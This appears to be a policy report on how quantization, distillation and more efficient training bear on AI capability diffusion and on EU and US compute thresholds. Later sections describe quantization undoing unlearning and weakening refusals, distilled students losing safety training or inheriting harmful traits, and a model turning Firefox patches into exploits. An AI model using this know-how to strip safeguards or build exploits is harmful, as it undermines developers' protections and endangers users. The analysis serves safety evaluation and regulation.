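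Li's method of selecting questions may have biased the result. To keep the test consistent, Li dropped questions that a less capable benchmark model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong. If some of the less capable models were also newer, this rule may have removed the questions on which small models had improved. Such a bias seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the prediction and the measurement.

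### Can a small model look things up?

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store the university's opening date in its weights. Li cites work showing that models are unreliable on less popular facts, and that retrieval, which means fetching a relevant text and placing it in the model's input, works where recall from the weights fails. Retrieval also changes which hardware matters, because facts stored in the weights take up fast, expensive memory, while a downloaded library can sit on an ordinary drive, where 500 GB costs little. The fetched text does need some room in the cache. For a model like Granite 4.1, 20,000 tokens of search results would take about 5 GB, which fits on a gaming card beside 4-bit weights.

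Looking things up therefore works well for isolated facts that somebody has written down. It works less well when a task depends on noticing that an obscure fact is relevant, because a model that has never learned of a chemical reaction or a software library may not search for it. Expert work often requires noticing the relevance of many obscure facts at once.

How much this protects society depends on the danger. Finding and exploiting software flaws seems to depend mostly on reasoning about code that the attacker can supply. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Because a published fix shows where the flaw is, the model's input already contained the most important fact. Fraud is similar, since it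 takes fluent language and some details about the victim, which the fraudster provides.

Biological weapons are a harder case. Search can find published protocols, but some of the practical knowledge needed to make them work in a laboratory has never been written down, so neither a large model nor a search engine would reliably provide it. There is little evidence on how a small model with good search compares with a large one in this field, so it would be unwise to treat small models' poorer recall of facts as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

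### How much of the fall comes from compression?

Quantization explains only a small part of the fall. Using fewer bits gives a one-time saving of at most fourfold. If providers had moved evenly from 16 bits to 4 over the three years that Roodman and Bye studied, and had passed on the whole saving, this would explain a 1.6-fold fall each year. The remaining eightfold would need other causes. Quantization contributes nothing to the Densing Law, which is based on the number of parameters, regardless of how many bits each one takes.

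Gundlach and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to separate the causes. They assumed that open-weight models sell at close to the cost of running them, because any company can offer them. For these models, the cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. After dividing out the fall in chip prices, they attribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 to algorithmic progress. The gap between open models and the whole market gives a rough measure of shrinking profit margins, which on their published figures is 1.2-fold a year for GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold for mathematics. These estimates differ so much that the method seems better at showing that margins matter than at showing how much.

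The factor of 3.2 is what remains after the other two factors are removed, so it combines the effects of distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and, presumably, quantization by providers. It also depends on the estimate of how fast computing gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4, but in the source they cite, performance per dollar rises by 30%, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the factor left for algorithms to about 3.5.

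Arithmetic per dollar may also understate how much newer chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The installed chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier. Some of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues credit to algorithms may instead come from faster memory and better connections between chips.

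The best available evidence on distillation compares models of the same size. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, and the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62% four months later. The same improvement in closed models, from Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini, had taken about six months. But the distilled model had also learned to reason at length, which can raise scores even without a teacher. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, it scored 55%. This is only one model on one test, but it suggests that roughly half of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to reason and half from having a strong teacher.

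Longer reasoning also raises a model's score without any change to its weights. In Epoch AI's ECI data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 when it answered directly and 139.1 with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 138.0 to 142.4 with 32,000 tokens. At 14 points a year, these gains equal about two and a half to four months of frontier progress. A home user gets this improvement without buying more memory for the weights, although the cache grows and answers take longer. At 75 tokens a second, 32,000 tokens take about seven minutes.

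| Cause | Estimated size | Effect on the memory one copy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per weight | At most 4-fold in total | Reduces it, once |
| Distillation, better training and data, mixture of experts | About 3-fold a year together, measured by price | The first two can reduce it; a mixture of experts doesn't |
| Longer reasoning | About 3 to 4 ECI points for the same model | None for the weights; enlarges the cache |
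| Cheaper chips | 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year per unit of arithmetic | None, though the machine may cost less |
| Lower profit margins | 1.2- to 2.5-fold a year | None |

Compression in the narrow sense of quantization and pruning is therefore a minor cause of the long-run trend. Distillation could be a major cause, but nobody has isolated its effect, and doing so will probably get harder as developers mix text from other models into every stage of training. Much of the rest comes from better training of small models. This is difficult for regulators because the hardware needed for a given capability would probably keep falling even if developers stopped compressing models.

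### Dearer machines in 2026

Rising hardware prices have partly offset this trend. By October 2026, the gaming card in Epoch AI's 2025 study had become about 3.4 times as expensive, at $8,500. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, that increase cancels about six months of progress for a buyer who needs the card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which overstates access to the best of them because they need a card this expensive.

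It is less clear how much of the increase is due to memory. Tom's Hardware reported severe shortages of the card, and a retail price during a shortage reflects demand for the whole product as well as the cost of its parts. The effect of memory prices is easier to see in the hardware needed for larger models. At Apple's rate of $25 per extra gigabyte, memory upgrades account for about two thirds of the estimated $16,000 price of a 512 GB Mac Studio. If memory prices doubled and Apple passed on the increase, the machine would cost around $26,000. A new AI model that needed half the memory would then reduce the price of the required machine to about $13,000.

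Higher prices delay access to new capabilities more than to old ones. The two prices of the gaming card are about fourteen months apart. On the Densing Law's trend, the number of parameters needed for a fixed skill would have fallen 16-fold in that time, so a model that took up 16 GB in August 2025 would have a successor of about 1 GB. The successor would store fewer obscure facts, but a buyer who wanted only the older model's skill at mathematics or programming could run the successor on an ordinary laptop instead of buying the card.

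## Does a compressed model keep the legal duties and test results of its original?

A 4-bit copy of a model usually keeps the legal status of its original, because the same training run produced its weights. A student model trained on the original's outputs usually doesn't, because European and American rules don't count the compute used to train the original. Compression alone seldom adds abilities, so a test result showing that the original can't do something dangerous usually holds for a copy, but a result showing that the original's safeguards work may not.

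### What Europe counts

The AI Act's two compute thresholds are measured differently. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission counts only operations that directly change the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, above which the law presumes systemic risk, a developer must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

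The wider count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly available data, because such data may look the same as other public text. Read literally, this exemption lets a company publish its own synthetic dataset and leave out the compute that produced it. The omitted compute would be small in a case like DeepSeek's, where generating the samples took at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

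A developer that merges existing models, or starts its training from existing weights, also counts the compute that trained those weights. Training at a lower numerical precision, such as 4-bit, doesn't reduce the count. But the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used for training a teacher for distillation, for evaluations, for failed experiments, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

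The law firm DLA Piper read the guidelines differently, advising that the compute used to create the original must be taken into account for both distilled and quantized versions. This fits the rule on existing weights for quantized versions, but it conflicts with the exclusion for teacher models when the version is distilled.

The guidelines partly support the firm's reading. The Commission notes that distillation and quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it treats everything the original provider does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's "lifecycle". *EU Commission* (2025), by another law firm, Orrick, reports that a provider's changes to its own model could create a new model under the earlier draft but never do under the final text. A student model that a company distills from its own teacher model might therefore count as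 a late stage of the teacher and keep all the teacher's duties.

That argument seems weak for a student with its own pretraining run, because such a run begins a new lifecycle. It is stronger when the company makes the student by pruning the teacher and retraining what is left, since that student starts from the teacher's weights. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

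### When another firm changes the model

A firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

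The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

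Oddly, the fallback means that a firm that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model becomes a provider if it can't find out how much compute the original used, but not if the original developer publishes the figure.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the firm also has to notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

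Outsiders who compress a model use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Quantizing a model with 100 billion active parameters, with a method that runs a million tokens of sample text through it, takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. That is tens of millions of times less than the 1.7 × 10^25 in the example. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its Qwen student also used far less than a third. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

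Critics object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites Hacker and Holweg's argument that the rule misses techniques such as knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts a model's intermediate numbers as it runs. Both can alter behaviour substantially with almost no compute. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions use small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute to materially change what open-weight models could do.

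The guidelines leave room for such cases because the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion". In its FAQ, however, the European Commission presents it as the condition for becoming a provider. Firms will probably rely on that simpler version.

The rule can also leave a model above the 10^25 threshold with no provider responsible for it at that level. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second firm used only 22% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test. The first developer's model is still below the threshold. The Commission could argue that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change, but the guidelines don't address this case.

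### New York's lost distillation clause

California and New York define a frontier model in nearly the same words, as Counsel Stack's copy of the California code and the New York State Senate's text show. Both definitions add the compute used for a developer's later modifications to that of the original training run. Both also count integer as well as floating-point operations, so low-precision training counts in full there too. Neither definition contains a rule on teacher models or synthetic data.

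New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

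The amending act repeals the whole 2025 article, including its distillation clause, and the replacement definition has no such clause. Before the amendments, the National Law Review wrote that the law would still include distilled models.

Losing the clause has a limited effect because it would not have covered the cheap student models that can run on a gaming card with much of their teacher's skill. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student would have cost less than $2,000. The clause would have applied to a company that distilled its own frontier model on a large scale.

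### One teacher, one copy and two students

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and makes a 4-bit copy. It also trains a student with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Another firm, which has only the teacher's outputs, trains a similar student with the same compute.

California and New York impose no duties on any of these models, because even the teacher used only half of the 10^26 operations set as the threshold. The last column of the table therefore multiplies every figure by four, which puts the teacher at 2 × 10^26 operations and the students at 8 × 10^24.

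| Model | European Union | California and New York, with four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model |
| 4-bit copy by the same company | Same model, so the same duties continue | Frontier model; New York requires a new transparency report only if the copy is "substantially modified" |
| 4-bit copy by another firm | The firm is not a provider unless the change is significant | Frontier model, but the firm is not a frontier developer |
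| Student by the same company | Unclear: ordinary duties if it is a separate model, systemic-risk duties if it is part of the teacher's lifecycle | Probably not a frontier model, unless it starts from the teacher's weights |
| Student by another firm, from outputs only | Ordinary duties, unless the Commission finds high-impact capabilities | Probably not a frontier model |

Counting the compute used to generate the training data would rarely change the European result. The student is 8 × 10^24 FLOP short of the systemic-risk threshold. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would have to write 40 trillion tokens to use that much compute, which is more text than most developers use for pretraining.

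The firm that has only the teacher's outputs doesn't have its weights, so it isn't modifying the teacher. The one-third rule applies only to the base model the firm starts from. If the firm bought the teacher's answers and kept them private, it should count the compute used to generate them, even though it probably doesn't know the teacher's size.

Responsibility for an outsider's 4-bit copy is also unclear. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the risks of larger modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the risks of smaller ones, including quantization, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly. In the two states, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A firm that only rounds the weights doesn't meet this definition,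 so only the original developer has duties.

A company might also keep the teacher private and sell only the student. The AI Act's duties generally depend on placing a model on the European market. The Commission's examples of that include using a model internally for processes essential to a product. Generating a student's training data might qualify, but the guidelines don't mention it. The state definitions are clearer, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training. In New York, a large developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The hidden teacher, with four times the compute, would therefore bring duties even though its student would not.

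### Should the teacher count?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose two solutions. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold about tenfold for models that learn from earlier ones. The second option would reduce the European threshold for students to 10^24 FLOP and the American one to 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the student at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would then be above the European threshold, while the fourfold version at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be just below the American one.

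The factor of ten is a rough choice. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one experiment in which distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, another in which distillation took 50 times less, and a reinforcement learning method that needed about a tenth of the usual steps. They also treat a tenfold reduction in a model's size as a tenfold saving in compute, although training compute depends on the amount of data too. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used over a thousand times less compute than its teacher's pretraining. Whether a student like that crossed 10^24 would depend almost entirely on whether the law also counted its base model's pretraining.

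*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) instead proposes changing how developers count cost and compute. A developer would count all the money and compute it used on a project, including for training its own teacher models and any versions it abandoned. It could leave out models and data that others had released freely, and work done purely to reduce risks to society. To stop a developer from splitting one project in two, regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released in roughly the previous six months. The developer would also have to submit an itemised report that auditors could check.

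Under these principles, the company's own student would count as 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and keep its teacher's status in Europe. The outside firm's student would stay near 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the firm would count only the queries it had bought.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek put the model's direct development cost at under $6 million, excluding the cost of R1, the model from which it had distilled some reasoning ability. The example is weaker than it first looked, because by DeepSeek's later figures, all of R1's own training stages took at most about a sixth as much compute as V3's pretraining. The loophole would be much larger for a small student model whose teacher took a lot of compute to train.

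One objection to both proposals is that an outside firm can't know how much compute went into training a closed teacher or generating each of its answers. The uncertainty about the answers hardly matters. A firm that buys 10 billion tokens at $10 per million pays $100,000, which at Heim and Koessler's prices would buy about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the student's own training. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of three without changing which side of a threshold the student falls on. Casper and colleagues allow such estimates, and they recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because a firm that buys answers always knows what it paid.

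The objection is more serious for the proposal to cover every student of a teacher above the threshold. A firm would need to know only whether the teacher was above it, and in Europe the Commission should know this from developers' notifications. But a developer may not know that its model has a teacher, because web pages can contain other models' answers, as those used to train DeepSeek-V3 did. If any amount of such text made a model a student, nearly every new model would be one, so the rule would have to set a minimum amount of teacher text or require proof of deliberate use.

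Investigators can sometimes detect distillation from the outside. Li describes one method that recognises traces of a teacher's expert-routing patterns in its students with over 94% accuracy. Li's own test compares the mistakes two models make on obscure facts, since unrelated models rarely give the same wrong answer. These methods can show that two models are related, but not how much compute was used to train either.

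Pistillo and Villalobos concede that their proposal would catch an unreleased teacher model only if regulators verified companies' reports and looked for models in internal use. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Do refusals and fairness survive rounding?

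A model's safeguards come mostly from later training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and avoid biased answers. These safeguards seem to survive compression to 4 bits about as well as the model's skills do. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) applied five compression methods to three leading models and tested them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, stereotypes and resistance to manipulated inputs. The 4-bit versions kept the trustworthiness of their originals, and moderate quantization improved some results on ethics and fairness.

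Trustworthiness fell significantly in models quantized to 3 bits and in models pruned to half their weights. Ordinary performance tests didn't reveal the extra risk, so a good benchmark score is not enough to show that a compressed model's safeguards still work.

The evidence on bias is similar. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization mostly preserved a model's existing biases, while pruning changed its behaviour at much lower levels of compression. The effects also differed between social groups, so an average score can hide harm to one group.

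Both studies tested models from before the current generation of reasoning models. Lotfi and colleagues saw 3-bit rounding change predictions most in uncertain cases. A borderline request is such a case because a model might either refuse or answer it, so in newer models, refusals of these requests are probably less stable under heavy compression than refusals of flagrant ones.

### Removed knowledge can come back

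Developers can also train a model further to make it forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Quantization can undo much of this forgetting. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model retained on average 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget, and that this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

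The likely reason is that careful unlearning changes each weight only slightly, and rounding erases small changes. In the earlier rounding example, where the scale was 0.2, a weight of 0.82 became 0.8. If unlearning had first moved that weight to 0.86, it would still have become 0.8. When this happens to most weights, the 4-bit version of the altered model is nearly the same as the 4-bit version of the original. Rounding to 8 bits uses much finer steps, so it preserves more of the change.

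The experiments mainly used news articles and books, not knowledge about weapons, so the percentages may differ for dangerous subjects. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, so a developer that relies on unlearning as a safeguard can't assume it will still work in the 4-bit files that home users prefer.

Refusals can fail in a related way, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. In Li's tests of obscure facts, refusals lowered the scores of heavily safety-trained models by tens of percentage points. If compression weakened the refusals without removing the knowledge, the smaller model would answer some questions that the original refuses.

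### Do students inherit safety training?

A student model learns what is in its training text, and most distillation text contains very little about safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) compared one of DeepSeek's students with the safety-trained Llama model it started from. The student did worse on safety tests, so learning to reason had removed some of its existing protection.

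When Li, Zuo and colleagues distilled their small model again, it lost mathematical skill. Safety training may be just as easy to overwrite, but their experiment didn't test this.

Student models can also pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher model with a certain trait write sequences of numbers, and removed any that referred to the trait. Students trained on the remaining sequences still acquired it, even in some experiments where the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour. This generally happened only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. Filtering the training text therefore protects a company that distils its own models less than one whose student starts from a different base model than the teacher.

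A developer can include refusals in the distillation text or give the student its own safety training. The student's safety depends on those choices, so the teacher's test results can't replace tests of the student.

### What hosts serve

Users who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company may not get the version that its developer tested. Li cites work by Gao and colleagues, who compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights, using about ten samples per prompt. For 11 of the services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain.

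The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause. A host might have quantized the model, fine-tuned it or used different settings for choosing tokens. The test also can't rule out changes to the other 20, because quantization is hard to detect from text alone. Li cites another study in which statistical tests of this kind missed quantization about half the time.

A host that quantizes a model to save money uses too little compute to become its provider under the one-third rule, and it doesn't count as a frontier developer under California or New York law. Switching hosts can therefore change a model's behaviour without creating a duty for anyone to retest it.

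### When a compressed version needs new tests

The original's results on dangerous capabilities are a reasonable upper limit for a copy that someone has only rounded or pruned. If the full model couldn't help with a weapon design, its 4-bit copy probably can't either. The limit doesn't hold if the developer relied on unlearning, because rounding may bring the knowledge back. It also doesn't hold if someone trained the model further during compression, as in the *ReQAT* study, where the 4-bit version outscored the original.

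Developers should check safeguards on every version that people will use. For a large model at 8 or 4 bits, it is probably enough to compare its refusals and bias with the original's and to run some long tasks, where compression does the most damage. At 3 bits or fewer, or after heavy pruning, the developer should repeat the full set of safety tests. A student model needs its own complete evaluation of both capabilities and safeguards, even if the same company made its teacher.

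The law leaves much of this to developers. In Europe, a provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing it throughout its lifecycle, including before key decisions, and the release of a 4-bit version would be a natural time to do so. New York requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough for a new report, and the developer could name bit widths and pruning levels there. Those duties don't extend to a host that does its own compression, so a customer who needs the tested version has to get it from the developer or run the published weights.

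## Do training thresholds still catch the most capable models?

The 10^26 FLOP threshold that California, New York and Illinois share no longer catches every frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still covers many of them, but it could start missing such models within a year or two if training keeps getting more efficient at the estimated rate.

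### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities and that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

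Outsiders had expected much larger numbers. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had estimated that the leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Past growth suggested a similar figure. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and Epoch AI estimated that pretraining compute then grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, it would reach about 10^27 FLOP after three years.

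Anthropic didn't say which models were below 10^26 or give a figure for any individual model. The statement covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic has kept internal, and the newest scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. Other leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so their models may well have used more compute.

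The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the Fable and Mythos models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have taken more than 10^26. He thinks the statement mainly concerns earlier Opus models. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, and now suggests about 450 billion active parameters with 60 training tokens for each:

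6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

These are one person's inferences from prices and hardware, but they show how the strongest Claude models could be above the threshold while most of the others are below it.

According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, which the state laws also count. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25, and the disclosure supports that position. But the disclosure also gave competitors useful information, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, so it is hard to see why the company would understate its compute.

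If Nesov is right, the state laws still apply to Anthropic as a company. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes its developer a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still need a published safety framework. But it would have to publish transparency reports only for new models above the threshold. A developer whose models all stayed below it would have no obligations under these laws, however capable the models were. Kaplan thinks a company might in future be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

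The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works better for now than one of 10^26. If the lower threshold would cover more Claude models, at least some of them must have taken between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, and the AI Act already presumes that such models pose systemic risk.

### Efficient training and compression

Quantization and pruning can't explain these low figures, because developers apply them after the training that the laws count. Better training text or a better model design can lower the count by letting a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The resulting model may still need a server full of data-centre chips to run.

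People confuse the two partly because they often appear in the same product. With better training data, a developer can make a small model as capable as last year's large one. Having fewer parameters reduces both the operations per training token and the memory needed to run the model. Customers see only that an equally capable model has become smaller and cheaper, and can't tell whether the developer compressed the old model or trained a new one. Regulators need to know, because stricter rules on compressed copies would not affect a new model that was below the threshold from the start.

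A distilled student model can stay well below a training-compute threshold because the compute-heavy learning happened during its teacher's training. Some Claude models may have been distilled this way. Nesov speculates that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from a Mythos model, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress in general.

### How fast does the required compute fall?

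The estimate that bears most directly on thresholds comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute when the training method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method, including the data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training method. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. At that rate, a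 tenfold fall takes about 15 months.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply a four- to fivefold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall. The full range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, because the compute of a student's final training run doesn't reflect everything that went into the student. Their figure therefore describes training without a teacher, and a developer with a strong teacher may need even less compute.

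Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of efficiency gains by experiment. They collected public training recipes and text datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold over the period, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined reduction of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

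That is far slower than sixfold, probably because the experiment covered only public methods, stopped at pretraining, and used ten million times less compute than the American threshold. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. But many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and a test at 10^19 FLOP captures little of that benefit.

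Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates such gains with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, frontier developers benefit more than small ones do, and the compute needed for a capability falls more slowly the further it has already fallen. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed the same rate at every scale. They based their estimate on leading models, so it is probably a better guide to what happens near 10^26 FLOP than to how soon a university group could match the result with 10^23 FLOP.

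*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives some sense of how the pace has changed. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
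| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, average k | Leading language models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama 3.1 | Leading language models | 20-fold | 9 months |

Progress may have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction errors of OpenAI's pretrained models on the company's own code have fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this. Capability scores haven't accelerated as much, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, so multiplying the sixfold estimate by seven would be premature.

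### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

Cheaper training helps both those who are behind and those who are ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper also describes a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders advance too. By the time an individual can afford a capability that only the richest developer once had, the richest developer has usually gone well beyond it.

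In their model, money buys operations and operations produce performance. A compute threshold applies to the number of operations, so cheaper chips let more developers cross it, while better algorithms let developers reach the same performance without crossing it. A run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. If a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years, the same run costs about $35 million in 2026.

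Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute it requires falls sixfold a year, then after about seven months a new model could have the same capability and fall below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. After about 23 months, it could also fall below 10^25, the threshold for the EU's presumption. Nesov's guesses imply a faster decline. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP when Anthropic trained it, and methods developed since are about three times as efficient, an equally capable model now needs only about 10^26.

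The access effect may be slower in practice, because leading developers often keep their best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A smaller company has to rediscover unpublished methods or hire someone who knows them. Open-weight releases and theft speed up access, because they spread a capability without any new training.

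The performance effect should help a threshold catch new capabilities as long as the leading developers keep making their training runs larger, which they did until recently. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3. By their formula, the remaining 0.25 units correspond to about 4.4 times as much training compute each year, close to Epoch AI's figure for the growth of pretraining compute. Had this growth continued, models just under a fixed threshold would have improved every year but still fallen further behind the frontier.

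Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on that pattern. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but 机器之心 reports that much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A rich developer can use compute to find better algorithms and then need less of it for the final training run. The performance effect survives in that the biggest spenders still lead, but the size of their largest run is now a weaker sign of how far ahead they are.

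Training compute was also never a good indicator of capability for some specialised models. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but note that specialised biological models may need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. Even the revoked US executive order's special threshold for biological models was a thousand times higher, at 10^23 FLOP.

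### Is a crude filter still good enough?

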